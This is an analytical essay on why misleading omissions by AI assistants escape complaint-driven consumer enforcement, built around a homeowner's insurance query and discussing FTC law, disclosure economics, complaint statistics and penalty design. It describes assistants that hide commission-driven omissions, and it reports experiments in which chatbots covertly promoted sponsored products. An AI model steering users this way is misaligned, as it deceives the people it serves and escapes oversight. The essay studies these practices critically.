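# Why users cannot complain about AI omissions they never notice

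## What counts as a misleading omission, and how a complaint system is meant to work

People use AI assistants, which are programs that answer questions in ordinary language, to compare products, summarise documents and get advice. Each answer includes some facts and options and leaves out others, and the user normally sees only the result. Consumer law has long covered companies that mislead their customers by leaving something out. But the authorities that enforce it often depend on customers to report problems, and customers cannot report an omission they never notice.

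Suppose a homeowner on a street that floods asks an assistant for home insurance. It lists three policies and describes each one accurately. A fourth insurer sells a cheaper policy that covers flood damage, but the assistant leaves it out because that insurer pays no commission to the company running the assistant. The homeowner buys one of the three listed policies.

An omission here is something relevant that an AI system leaves out of an answer, ranking or summary. It is misleading if it leaves a reasonable user with a false impression on a point that could change a decision. The homeowner thinks she has seen the best policies for her street, but the omitted fourth policy could have changed what she bought. Her case also involves steering, which means designing a system to pursue an aim that its users do not know about. An omission can be misleading without steering, because a bug that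 dropped the fourth policy would leave her with the same false impression.

### Selections, refusals and gaps

Most omissions are harmless, and many are useful. Few people who ask about home insurance want to read about forty policies, and leaving out a policy that costs more and lacks flood cover saves the homeowner time.

An open refusal also withholds information, but the user knows that something was withheld. If the assistant says it does not recommend insurers, the user can go to a broker.

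Gaps in knowledge are harder to separate from misleading omissions, because they can create the same false impression. Suppose the fourth insurer launched its policy yesterday. If the assistant gives the date of its price data, the homeowner knows roughly what she might be missing. If it gives no date, she may well draw the wrong conclusion, but it is hard to blame anyone for omitting a policy that nobody could yet have loaded into the system. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) addresses a similar difficulty in its proposed standards against false statements by AI systems. The standards would generally excuse a false statement that was reasonable given the information available at the time, including whatever the system could easily access. If a developer or owner should reasonably have given the system the missing information, the standards would plausibly hold that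 company responsible as if the system had made the statement knowingly.

That rule also works well for omissions. A comparison service might never load the products of insurers that pay no commission. Its assistant would then have no information about the fourth policy to withhold, but the company would be responsible for that gap.

Judging an omission requires a baseline, some idea of what the answer should have contained, because every answer leaves something out. For home insurance, the baseline is fairly easy to state. It is the policies on sale at the homeowner's address, with their prices and flood terms. For other requests, it is much harder to state. Sayyed (2026), in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Policy Statement*, gives the examples of advice about a marriage, a draft of a persuasive essay and a judgment on a contested historical question. Many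 answers to such requests are defensible, so a regulator has no single best output against which to measure a distortion. He would confine enforcement to what someone can verify, such as whether a system followed a stated constraint or consulted identified sources. Under that approach, the baseline depends a good deal on what the homeowner asked for and what the service promised her. For example, if the service advertises a search of the whole market, the baseline includes every policy available to her.

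Comparable systems might also provide a baseline. Evans and colleagues suggest judging whether a false statement was negligent by comparing it with what other AI systems, designed for similar purposes, would state in a very similar situation. They note that systems with similar incentives may make similar errors. For example, if every insurance assistant earns commission, they all have a reason to leave out the same insurer. The evaluators could build their own system for comparison, but that could be expensive in many domains.

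### The legal tests

In the United States the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the federal ban on deceptive business practices, and since 1983 it has had a policy statement that sets out three elements of deception. ICLE, the International Center for Law & Economics, lists them in comments on the FTC's 2026 proposal about AI systems with undisclosed aims, the same proposal that Sayyed addresses:

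- There must be a representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead the consumer.
- The FTC judges it from the perspective of a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances.
- It must be material, meaning likely to affect the consumer's conduct or decision about a product.

The test explicitly covers omissions. Materiality is the easy part of the homeowner's case to prove, because price and flood cover were what she was shopping for. No one has to show that the company meant to mislead her, because, as Sayyed notes, a company's motive is irrelevant to liability for deception.

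What a reasonable user expects from the assistant is harder to determine. According to Sayyed, the FTC can sometimes presume what consumers believe in omission cases, but at other times it needs evidence. For an implied claim that is not clear on its face, that evidence might be a survey, consumer testimony or a copy test, which checks how people read an advertisement. Most people may assume that an assistant considers every insurer, or they may have used enough comparison websites to assume that somebody is paying for placement. Reading the answer on the homeowner's screen would not show which of these most people assume.

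Sayyed also wants the FTC to treat all hidden aims alike. He argues that an undisclosed safety refusal steers a user away from her objective in the same formal sense as an answer that reflects an undisclosed political aim. Unless there is evidence that consumers expect one and not the other, he thinks both need disclosure or neither does. This seems right as a reading of the three elements, and it makes the insurance example simpler than many real cases, since few people would defend the hidden commission but many would defend a hidden safety rule.

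Sayyed also notes that, under the 1983 policy, the FTC expects market incentives to restrain deception when a product is inexpensive, often bought and easy to evaluate, and it looks closely at the practice before issuing a complaint. Many AI services are cheap, and people use them repeatedly and compare them side by side. But Sayyed grants that consumers will find some outputs harder to evaluate than others. The homeowner could easily judge whether her assistant writes clearly, but she probably asked it for a list because she didn't know the insurance market, and without that knowledge she couldn't judge whether the list was complete.

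There is also a dispute about whether the answer itself can be the deceptive act. ICLE argues that a chatbot's answers are expressive products that the First Amendment protects, and that the FTC should aim its deception cases at false or misleading claims in advertising and marketing. If that is correct, the homeowner's complaint has to rest on what the company promised about its assistant, and a company that promised little faces little risk. A product list shaped by commissions does look more like advertising than an answer about history does, so hers may be one of the easier cases for a regulator, though somebody would still have to bring it.

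The European Union and the United Kingdom have consumer rules on misleading omissions as well.

Developers also publish their own standards. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company intends the models behind its products to behave. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that a September 2025 revision added a section called "No other objectives", and that an August 2026 revision added one called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". Both subjects matter to the homeowner, because a secret preference for insurers that pay commission is an extra objective, and a service that covers only part of the market has a limit it could mention. But she cannot tell from a single answer whether the model behaved as intended, so a document about intended behaviour is of limited use to her.

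### A scheme built around false statements

*Truthful AI*, by Evans and colleagues, describes five roles in a society that tries to hold AI systems to a standard. A developer produces the system, and a certifier evaluates it before release. A principal decides where to use it and may set its objectives. A user receives what the system writes, and an adjudicator evaluates some of its statements after release. One organisation can fill several roles, and some roles may be empty. In the insurance example, the principal is the company that runs the assistant and collects the commissions. It may have built the assistant on another company's model, so the developer might know nothing about the commissions.

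Evans and colleagues want AI systems to be what they call broadly truthful, which includes not using true statements to mislead. But they think that goal is too vague to enforce, since developers would not know what to do and evaluators would not know what counts as a violation. So they settle on a narrower standard, under which a system should avoid stating falsehoods. This standard disregards why the system made a statement and how any particular listener reacted to it, and it should almost never require a system to disclose any particular information. They would penalise a "negligent falsehood", a statement that is unacceptably likely to be false when an AI system could feasibly have recognised this.

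One of their reasons for judging statements rather than harm is that a standard requiring proof of damage would be expensive to apply and could miss people who suffered from a deception without realising it. Judging the words avoids this problem, at least for false statements, because a stranger can check them even if the victim never noticed the deception, but an omission leaves no words to check.

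If someone reports the homeowner's answer, the adjudicator identifies its claims, then asks whether each one is unacceptably likely to be false and whether an AI system should have recognised that. The three descriptions all pass because they are accurate.

The sentence introducing the policies might still be judged inaccurate. Evans and colleagues propose that evaluators give an ambiguous statement an accuracy score between 0 and 1 for each interpretation, weight each score by how likely a listener is to interpret the statement that way, and add the results. Suppose the assistant opened with "Here are your options for flood-prone streets", and 60% of listeners would read this as "these are all the good options" (accuracy 0) while 40% would read it as "these are some options" (accuracy 1). The weighted score is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.4, which a strict adjudicator might well treat as a violation.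 If the assistant opened with "Here are three policies" instead, far fewer people would infer that the list was complete, and the score would be closer to 1. The homeowner loses the same amount of money with either wording. Evaluators using this standard can therefore catch an omission when the wording implies that nothing is missing, but a careful company can avoid such wording.

Even in the favourable version of the scheme, adjudication of a particular statement begins when somebody reports it. The homeowner has no reason to report an answer if everything she can check in it is correct.

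Evans and colleagues offer some ways around the problem. In one, which they call truthfulness amplification, a user questions the system, for instance by asking whether a day of her own research would change her view much. If the homeowner asks whether any cheaper policy covers floods and the assistant wrongly answers no, it has made a false statement that an adjudicator can assess, rather than just omitting something. This clever method takes little effort and would probably catch a good many omissions. But it requires a system that knows enough to answer such questions and does so truthfully, and users who think to ask even when nothing seems amiss.

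Two of their other suggestions do not depend on a user becoming suspicious. Evaluators could search a system's first few hundred real conversations, with the users' consent, even if nobody has reported a problem. Independent organisations could test systems already in use and publish the results. As Evans and colleagues describe them, both methods would check for falsehoods, so the homeowner's answer could still pass. They would have to be adapted to check for omissions.

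### What a complaint requires

In complaint-driven enforcement, the authority acts mainly when a harmed person reports a problem. This can work tolerably well when the harm is visible. Suppose the assistant had wrongly told the homeowner that one of the three policies covered floods. She would find out when the insurer rejected her claim. The false statement would still be in her chat history, and she could send it to a regulator with the rejection letter. A complaint like this requires her to notice the problem, attribute it to the assistant, report it and prove it.

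She has very little to notice. Her policy is real, costs what the assistant quoted, and may even pay out after a flood, but she pays more each year than she had to. This is an unnoticed omission, a misleading omission whose victim does not know anything is missing.

If a neighbour later mentions the fourth policy, the homeowner still has to connect it with the assistant. She will first think of other explanations, such as that the policy is new, the price has dropped, or she phrased her question badly. To suspect the commission, she would have to guess at a business arrangement that nobody has told her about.

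If she does suspect an omission, she needs evidence and an authority that accepts such complaints. She can't point to a false sentence, because the AI described all three policies on its list accurately. She can submit the list along with the fact it left out, which she had to learn somewhere else.

Proving the omission would be harder still. She would want to show that the fourth policy was on sale at her address that day, that the assistant had, or should have had, access to it, that a reasonable user would have expected the list to include it, and that it could have changed her choice. The insurer can help with the date and the price, but the company that runs the assistant holds the evidence about what the assistant could access and why it left the policy out. Asking the assistant the same question again may not help much, since the second answer can differ from the first.

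## Why people do not notice what an answer leaves out

The homeowner is unlikely to notice that the fourth insurance policy is missing. Even a user who reads every word and checks every price could easily miss the omission.

### What the user can and cannot see

The three descriptions on the homeowner's list are accurate, so looking them up would reveal nothing wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a paper on how regulators respond to errors in AI output, describes a similar problem with advertisements inside seemingly neutral answers. These can steer users without being inaccurate, and they are difficult to falsify. Checking the list might even give the homeowner more reason to trust it, because everything she looked up would turn out to be right.

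A user would spot the gap at once if she could compare her answer with a fuller one, but the assistant shows her only the answer it gave. In a supermarket she walks past the brands she doesn't buy, and a search engine links to further pages of results even if she never opens them. A chat answer that lists three policies looks finished. She could ask a second assistant, but she would need a reason to doubt the first, and if the two lists differed she still wouldn't know whether either was complete.

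Users also find it difficult to compare answers, because an assistant writes a new one for each user in a private conversation. Everyone who passes a billboard, by contrast, sees the same advertisement, so one passer-by who knows the product can complain on behalf of the rest. If two neighbours ask an assistant about the same street and get different lists, they will probably have worded their questions differently, or one will have mentioned a basement, and both will attribute the difference to that.

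A user who assumes that commissions didn't affect her answer may be right. Suppose an assistant would name a particular insurer's policy in 70 of every 100 answers if it ignored commissions, but names it in only 40 because it considers them. Sixty of every 100 users now don't see the policy, but 30 of them wouldn't have seen it anyway. None of the 60 can tell from her own answer whether the commission made the difference. Someone would have to collect many answers to see the drop from 70 to 40.

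Finally, a user may never find out what an answer left out. Economists call something a credence good if the buyer cannot judge its quality even after using it. Car repairs are an example. If a garage replaces a part and the car runs well, the driver still doesn't know whether the old part was worn out. The completeness of an AI's answer can be just as hard to judge. A flood would show a homeowner whether her policy pays, but not whether a better one was on sale when she asked the AI about insurance.

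People later discover some omissions. If an assistant summarises a medicine leaflet and leaves out a dangerous interaction, the patient may fall ill and then read the leaflet herself. Paying too much or never hearing of a better option is much less likely to prompt someone to check what was left out, and those are the losses one would expect from an assistant that favours its sponsors.

### The case for treating silence as bad news

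There is a good argument that omissions should not matter much, because buyers can learn from what a seller doesn't tell them. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published work on disclosure in which buyers treat silence as bad news, so every seller except the worst discloses.

Suppose sellers' products are spread evenly in quality from 0 to 100. Each seller knows its product's quality and can prove it for free or stay silent, but it can't lie. Buyers pay a dollar for each point of quality they expect.

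If nobody discloses, buyers expect average quality and pay $50. A seller with a quality of 80 would lose $30 by staying silent, so it proves its quality, and so does every other seller above 50. Buyers can then infer that the silent sellers lie between 0 and 50, so they pay them $25. That gives every seller above 25 a reason to disclose, which lowers the price for silent sellers to $12.50, then $6.25, and eventually towards zero. In the end, only a seller with a quality of 0 has nothing to gain by disclosing.

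The result still holds when disclosure has a small cost. If proving quality costs $5 and only sellers below some cutoff c stay silent, buyers pay silent sellers c/2, the average of that group. A seller exactly at the cutoff earns the same by disclosing or staying silent, so c − 5 = c/2. This gives c = 10, so nine in ten sellers still disclose.

If this worked for AI assistants, the homeowner would need little help from a regulator. A service that searches the whole market and takes no commission would want to say so with every answer. Once the honest services did this, she could infer that an assistant without such a statement probably takes commissions, and she could shop around. Some people already have the necessary suspicion. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) describes a small survey from April 2025 in which 56.3% of 48 participants expected advertisements in chatbot answers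 within a year, and only 12.5% thought this would not happen.

The main problem is that the buyers in this model know what the seller could have disclosed. Quality is a single number that everyone knows exists, so buyers notice when a seller doesn't disclose it. But if it has never occurred to the homeowner that an assistant might earn commissions, she won't find it odd that the answer doesn't mention them. Even if she knows about commissions in general, the answer omits many other things, including the date of its price data and the insurers it couldn't reach. She can't treat every omission as bad news and still get any use out of the assistant.

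The result fails even if only some buyers are unaware. Suppose one buyer in five reasons as the model assumes, while the other four assume that a silent seller is average and pay $50. A silent seller then earns 0.2 × c/2 + 0.8 × 50 on average, or 0.1c + 40. Setting this equal to c gives a cutoff of about 44, so 44% of sellers stay silent even though disclosure is free. If half the buyers were unaware, a third of sellers would still stay silent.

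Other assumptions fail as well:

- In the model, the seller with the good product does its own disclosing. Here the fourth insurer has the good news and would gladly share it, but the assistant controls what appears in the answer.
- Sellers in the model can prove their quality. A company can't easily prove that its assistant's lists are complete, and may not know what the assistant tends to leave out. If a bug dropped the fourth policy, the company's silence is innocent.
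- Disclosure in the model doesn't make the product worse. An assistant that listed every limit of every answer would be tiresome to use, so even an honest company has a reason to keep quiet about most of them.

### How people respond to missing information

Even people who know that a seller is holding something back tend to be too trusting. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this with a laboratory game. A sender had private information about quality and could either report it truthfully or withhold it. A receiver then had to act on what the sender had or hadn't disclosed. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about withheld information, in both their actions and their stated beliefs.

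The senders seem to have understood this. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to act, and their expectations were accurate on average. An earlier working-paper version of *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* reports that senders disclosed less often than the theory predicts, and attributes the lack of voluntary disclosure in real markets to receivers' faulty inferences. A column on VoxEU, an economics research website, concludes that policymakers should help customers to understand "the sound of silence".

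Jin and colleagues found that receivers were too trusting when they did not get repeated feedback. Presumably a player who keeps discovering that silence meant low quality will learn to distrust it. The homeowner cannot learn this, because nothing ever shows her how good the list was. She is also worse placed than the receivers because anyone playing a game about disclosure knows that there is something to disclose.

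Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher (2024), in *The illusion of information adequacy*, studied a situation closer to hers. They presented 1,261 participants with a hypothetical scenario, giving some full information and others roughly half of it. The title names a bias they propose adding to the known ones: people rarely pause to consider what they might be missing, so they assume they have enough information to understand the situation. A person about to buy insurance has money at stake, unlike someone reading a hypothetical scenario, and might well look further. But she would still have to decide when to stop, and a list that seems adequate gives her a reason to stop early.

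### Hidden sponsorship in chatbot answers

*Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reports that Google extended advertising to its AI-written search summaries on desktop in May 2025, and that OpenAI began piloting advertisements in ChatGPT in January 2026. The paper builds on an experiment by Wu and colleagues, who tested 23 leading models and found that most would recommend a sponsored flight at roughly twice the price when an operator's instructions nudged them to. The operator is the company that runs the assistant, so this is close to the homeowner's case.

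That experiment measured what the models did but included no users who might have noticed. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports two experiments with users. The researchers asked 2,012 frequent eBook readers in the United States to each choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495 real titles. Some participants used an ordinary search engine, and the rest talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading models of the time, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers randomly designated a fifth of the books as "sponsored" but did not tell the participants in four of the five groups.

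Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether they had perceived any bias or promotion, and asked those who said yes to point out the promoted books. To calculate the detection accuracy in the table, they took the percentage of each participant's chosen books that were sponsored and averaged it over the group. Anyone who reported no bias scored zero.

| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy |
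|---|---|---|
| Search engine that ranked sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that showed sponsored books first but described all books neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote them and hide that it was doing so | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Random choice would have produced about 20% in the middle column, so the chatbot that hid its intent roughly doubled the rate at which people chose sponsored books. Only 14.6% of participants in that group reported any bias, compared with 22.3% in the group whose chatbot promoted books openly. Even in a fifth group, which received an advance warning and saw "Sponsored" labels throughout, detection accuracy reached only 35.1%.

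Participants who reported bias were quite good at identifying it, with an accuracy of 80.1% when the promotion was open and 68.0% when it was hidden. Most of the failures happened earlier, when people saw no reason to look for bias. These participants also had a researcher asking them directly whether they had noticed any. Ordinary users don't get that prompt, so the share who would raise the matter themselves is probably even lower.

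Salvi and colleagues found that the openly promotional chatbot wrote on average 67 more words about a sponsored book than about the others. It often added caveats to the other books or described them flatly. These two tactics were more strongly associated with people choosing sponsored books than any form of praise was, but their use was left to the models, so the association may not be causal. The researchers compare the effect to "selective neglect".

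The chatbots neglected the unsponsored books but still showed them on the screen. People would probably notice a missing book less often than a neglected one. Detection was highest where the chatbot pushed hardest and close to zero where it only changed the order of the books, which suggests that people were reacting to the sales talk. An assistant that drops an option produces no sales talk. The chatbots also drew on only five books per query, compared with fifty for the search engine, but the researchers asked about promotion, so the results don't show whether anyone noticed the narrower choice.

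People may notice more outside the experiment. The researchers asked participants not to look up the books online, which ruled out the most obvious way of checking. The books cost $7.40 on average, and the session took about 11 minutes. Someone choosing a mortgage would presumably take more care, and people may become more alert to advertising in chatbots as they grow used to it. Still, most participants noticed nothing, even though they were regular readers choosing something they knew about.

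The experiment also tested whether people regretted their choices. Each participant could keep the book or take a dollar instead, and the share who kept it did not differ significantly between the groups. Then the researchers revealed which books they had sponsored and offered the same choice again. In the groups whose chatbot had promoted books, the share keeping theirs fell by about five percentage points. So some people cared about the sponsorship once they knew, but nothing about the book itself had alerted them, as one would expect with a credence good. Most kept to their original decision, perhaps because they had lost little. The researchers had picked the sponsored books at random, so a sponsored book could easily have been as good as any other.

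People do notice cruder methods of influence. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025) studied how users react to "dark patterns" (manipulative designs) in chatbot conversations. In one scenario, the chatbot recommended particular Amazon products for better sleep without being asked for products, and participants overwhelmingly recognised this as manipulative advertising. They also reacted at once when a chatbot posed as a licensed mental health counsellor, and many doubted a politically slanted answer about an election. *Beyond Accuracy* mentions users who complained that ChatGPT had nudged them towards a nutrition programme during a conversation about sushi.

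These findings show that users do not accept everything a chatbot tells them. But in each case the chatbot added something that looked out of place, and the user could point to it. The homeowner asked for insurance policies and got them, so nothing in the answer looked out of place.

A user who never suspects anything could still protect herself by making a habit of asking for a table. *Just Ask for a Table* reports that a user prompt of thirty tokens (perhaps two dozen words) defeated sponsored recommendations in twelve models. In the flight experiment, though, the cheaper option was one the model could have recommended. A table can't include the fourth insurer's products if the company never loads them.

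### Where the 90% figure comes from

The FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, proposed in July 2026, attributes to an AI developer the finding that consumers accept outputs "without conducting any further fact checking over 90% of the time" (as quoted by the law firm Steptoe). If the figure were accurate, it would be strong evidence that users rarely scrutinise answers.

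The FTC took the figure secondhand. Sayyed identifies its source as a March 2026 Forbes column by Ted Ladd, headlined "Anthropic: 91% of Users Do Not Fact-Check AI. Let's Fix That". PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026) also describes the source as a column citing research by Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. The figure likely originated in Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026), published less than two weeks before the column. It reports that users checked facts in 8.7% of conversations and did not in the other 91.3%.

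Anthropic measured something narrower than either the headline or the FTC's sentence suggests. It had a Claude model classify 9,830 Claude.ai conversations from one week in January 2026, each with several exchanges, for 11 behaviours, including whether the user "checks facts and claims that matter". Anthropic counted conversations rather than users, and the same person may check facts in one conversation and not in the next, so the result does not mean that 91% of users never check. The classifier also had access only to what people typed, so a user who checked a claim in another browser tab, or already knew it was right, would count as not having checked. Anthropic acknowledges this, and adds that its sample probably leans towards early adopters who are comfortable with AI. Some conversations also contain no facts that need checking, such as those where people want help with a design or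 a poem.

The figure is good evidence that users seldom check facts within the conversation, but weak evidence about anything else. Sayyed objects that it may show reliance on AI systems, but doesn't show what people expect about the objectives that developers train into them. Even if users checked every fact in every output, they would still miss many omissions.

Another of the 11 behaviours, identifying when the AI might be missing context, is somewhat more relevant and appeared in 20.3% of the conversations. It mostly concerns what the AI didn't know rather than what it left out, but it does require the user to think about gaps. The rate was 22.8% when users built on earlier replies and 5.7% when they didn't. It was 15.8% in conversations where Claude produced something like a document or a piece of code, compared with 21.0% elsewhere. Anthropic suggests that people may question polished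 work less because it looks finished, but says they might also be testing the work somewhere else. If the first explanation is right, a neat list of three policies could discourage users from asking whether any are missing.

### Who does notice

An insurance broker who saw the homeowner's list would probably notice that the fourth insurer was missing, because experts already know roughly what a full answer contains. But brokers seldom need to ask an assistant which insurers cover floods. People mostly ask about things they don't know, so those best able to spot an omission are the least likely to ask the question. None of the experiments above compared experts with novices, so they don't show how large the difference is.

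Someone without expertise can also notice an omission if she already knows the answer. A homeowner who bought the fourth policy last month might ask the assistant about policies out of curiosity and find hers missing. She isn't harmed and may not think the omission worth reporting, but she knows the policy exists, which the victim does not. Journalists and researchers can deliberately look up the answer before they ask, and an AI grader with a good list of the policies on the market might be able to do the same.

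The omitted party, here the fourth insurer, has the strongest motive to look for the omission. It knows that its policy exists, what it costs and where it is sold, and it may lose a customer each time the assistant leaves it out. An employee can type in the homeowner's question and see within a minute whether the policy appears. Publishers and authors can run a similar check when an assistant summarises a subject they have covered. Any of these parties may still lack a legal remedy for an omission they find.

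An insurer that notices it has been left off an assistant's list can't tell from a few answers whether the cause is a commission, a bug or a reasonable judgment that its policy is worse. It is also inclined to think its own product belongs there, so some of its suspicions will be wrong. For many other omissions, nobody who knows the missing fact would want to check for it. If an assistant summarises a loan agreement and leaves out the fee for early repayment, the lender knows about the fee but has little reason to check the summary.

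## What happens to enforcement that waits for complaints

Sociologists of law have argued that few injuries lead to disputes, in part because many victims never realise they have been injured.

*The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (Felstiner, Abel and Sarat, 1981) divides the path from injury to complaint into naming, blaming and claiming. Naming is recognising that an experience was harmful. Blaming is holding somebody responsible and believing that something could be done about it. Claiming is asking that person or company for a remedy. In one example, shipyard workers who installed asbestos insulation took it for granted that they would have trouble breathing after ten years. Asbestosis became grounds for compensation only when the workers came to see their condition as a problem, which they could then blame on their employer or the manufacturer.

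The homeowner who never hears of the fourth policy hasn't reached the naming stage. Felstiner and colleagues would call her loss an "unperceived injurious experience". Their example is people who live downwind of a nuclear test site and don't know they have cancer, and they suggest asking whether those responsible for the radiation are manipulating what people find out. The company behind the homeowner's assistant needs to do less to conceal the harm, because cancer eventually causes symptoms, while an overpriced insurance policy may never give her any sign that something is wrong.

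### What easier complaints can change

Felstiner and colleagues say most injuries drop out at the early stages. This made them wary of reforms such as small claims courts and waived court costs, which mostly help people who already have a dispute. Shorter complaint forms and lower fees have the same limitation, so they don't help the homeowner, who doesn't know she has anything to claim.

In October 2020 the FTC cut the complaint process on its website from seven steps to two, removed much of the text and told visitors that their reports would help protect their community. *Amplifying Consumers' Voice* (Grosz and Raval, 2024) found that completed online complaints rose by 28% in the following month. The number of visitors did not change, so the whole increase came from people finishing complaints they would previously have abandoned. The new complaints also more often included useful details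 such as the company's name. But a shorter form doesn't help people who don't know they have lost money, because they have no reason to visit a site for reporting fraud.

Chatbots have an even easier form of complaint, a thumbs-down button that takes one click and sends the complaint directly to the company. But the homeowner got a clear and accurate answer, so they would be more likely to click thumbs-up.

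The European Union's AI Act provides a more formal channel. Under Article 85, anyone with grounds to believe someone has infringed the Act can complain to a market surveillance authority, a public body that checks whether products comply with the rules. The complainant need not be the victim, so the fourth insurer could use it. But the right covers only infringements of the Act, and a misleading omission may break ordinary consumer law instead. The insurer would also have to discover the omission before it had grounds to complain.

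### The arithmetic of an unnoticed omission

A hypothetical example shows how much noticing matters. Suppose an assistant leaves the cheaper policy out of its answers to 200,000 users, and each pays £50 more than necessary, a total loss of £10 million. If one user in 1,000 notices, and 5% of those who notice complain to an authority, it receives 10 complaints. Now suppose the assistant had instead quoted a false price, which also cost each user £50, but which 60% of them noticed when the bill came. If 5% of those users complained, the authority would receive 6,000 complaints.

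| | False price | Missing policy |
|---|---|---|
| Total loss | £10 million | £10 million |
| Users who notice | 120,000 | 200 |
| Complaints | 6,000 | 10 |
| Cost of repaying everyone who complained | £300,000 | £500 |

If the authority makes the company repay only the people who complained, the omission costs the company £500. A form as successful as the FTC's new one would raise the number of complaints about the missing policy from 10 to about 13. Even if every user who noticed complained, the company would repay £10,000, a thousandth of the total loss.

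These results depend heavily on the guess that one user in 1,000 notices. If 14.6% noticed, as with the hidden promotion in the eBook experiment by Salvi and colleagues, there would be 1,460 complaints, and an authority could hardly overlook that many. The share who notice a missing policy, with no researcher asking about bias, is probably much lower than 14.6%, though it may be higher than one in 1,000.

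A good investigator might need only one of those ten complaints, but a smaller service might not receive any. If the assistant had 2,000 users instead of 200,000, the same assumptions would give about a one in ten chance of receiving even one complaint. A specialist service with a few thousand customers could leave out the same policy for years without anybody reporting it.

### How many harmed people complain

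The gap between harm and complaints is hard to measure because most research also begins with people who know they have a problem. Kritzer (2011) reviews decades of surveys on how people respond to legal problems in *The antecedents of disputes*, and notes that in practice these studies start with injuries or grievances that people have already perceived. The public looks fairly assertive in such studies. In one English study he cites, only about one person in twenty with a non-trivial problem took no action. People who didn't complain commonly say that nothing could be done, that they didn't want the hassle or that they feared the consequences, all of which are reasons they could give only if they knew about the problem.

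To count the people who don't know, researchers need a list of victims that doesn't come from the victims. Raval (2018), in *Whose Voice Do We Hear in the Marketplace?*, had such lists for nine consumer protection cases, because the companies' own databases recorded their customers. Raval, an economist at the FTC, compared them with the complaints that public agencies and Better Business Bureaus had received. (The bureaus are private organisations that take complaints about companies.) Five of the nine cases give an idea of the range:

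| Case | Victims | Complaints | Complaints per 1,000 victims | Approximate average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Case B" (company not disclosed) | 12,311,307 | 4,271 | 0.35 | $40–$90 |
| SimplePure (dietary supplements) | 681,124 | 650 | 0.95 | $90 |
| Platinum (payday loan applications) | 69,576 | 510 | 7.3 | $110 |
| PHLG (money transfers in imposter scams) | 2,641 | 289 | 109.4 | $500 |
| MoneyNow (business opportunities) | 1,801 | 259 | 143.8 | $2,800 |

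Victims complained far more often when they had lost hundreds or thousands of dollars. Those who lost around $100 or less, closer to what the homeowner might overpay, filed between 0.35 and 7.3 complaints per 1,000 victims across the nine cases. The rate in the invented example is 0.05 per 1,000, about a seventh of the lowest rate Raval measured. This lower rate seems plausible for an omission, since the victims of these frauds presumably had more to notice.

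Raval's rates may well be too high for fraud in general. He needed at least 150 complaints about a company for his statistics to work, and he could use only cases the authorities had already brought and finished. A fraud that hardly anyone reported could not have entered his sample.

Surveys give a higher figure. *To Whom Do Victims of Mass-Market Consumer Fraud Complain?* (Anderson, 2021) used three surveys that the FTC sponsored between 2005 and 2017. About 45% of victims complained to someone other than family and friends, usually the seller or manufacturer. Only 4.8% complained to a government agency or a Better Business Bureau, and fewer than 3% complained to a government agency. The 5% in the example is roughly based on the 4.8% figure. A survey can count only victims who can describe what happened to them, whereas a company's database also includes customers who never realised they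 had been defrauded. That may be one reason Anderson's rate is several times higher than Raval's rates for small losses, although the two also studied different frauds.

In Anderson's breakdown by type of fraud, 61% of people billed for something they had never agreed to buy complained to somebody, as did 58% of those who paid for a product that never arrived. Fewer than 20% complained after buying a fraudulent computer repair or credit card insurance. An unfamiliar charge or a missing parcel is easy to notice, but a computer repair is a credence good, meaning that buyers often can't judge its quality even after paying for it. These frauds also differ in the sums involved and the embarrassment they cause, but the pattern is what one would expect if many victims never realize they were defrauded.

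The best measurement of how often injured people complain comes from medicine, because outsiders can review hospital records. Localio, Lawthers and Brennan (1991) used a random sample of patients hospitalised in New York State in 1984. A review of their records identified 280 patients injured by negligent treatment. Matching these patients with statewide claims data showed that eight had filed a malpractice claim, or about 1.5% after weighting the sample to represent the state.

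Comparing only the totals would have hidden most of this gap. Localio and colleagues estimated 27,179 negligent injuries in the state and 3,570 claims, a ratio of 7.6 to 1. The share of negligent injuries that led to a claim was well below the 13% this ratio suggests, because most of the claims in the sample concerned treatment that did not meet the study's definition of a negligent injury. An authority that relied on claims to find bad doctors would have missed nearly all the negligence and spent much of its time on other cases.

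The study doesn't show how many of the 272 patients who filed no claim knew that negligence had injured them. Some may have known and chosen not to sue, and a lawsuit is a much bigger undertaking than a complaint to a regulator. Still, these were physical injuries serious enough to show up in hospital records.

### Making the penalty larger

If few violations come to light, an authority could punish those few more severely. Economists have a rule for how large the penalty should be, well known today in large part because of a 1968 article by Gary Becker. Let h be the harm from a violation and p the detection probability, meaning the chance that somebody finds the violation and it leads to a sanction. A company that faces a penalty F with probability p expects to pay p × F, which equals the harm it causes when F = h/p.

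In the missing-policy example, each violation causes £50 of harm. Ten of the 200,000 victims complain, so if every complaint succeeds, p is 1 in 20,000. The penalty would have to be £50 × 20,000, or £1 million for each proven case. Ten such penalties add up to £10 million, the users' total loss. For the false price, p is 3%, so a penalty of about £1,667 per case would be enough.

Polinsky and Shavell (1998) apply this reasoning to punitive damages, which are awarded on top of compensation. They argue that, to deter harm, courts should ordinarily award punitive damages if, and only if, the injurer has a significant chance of escaping liability. A company that leaves something out of an answer is very likely to escape liability, so their argument strongly supports a large multiple.

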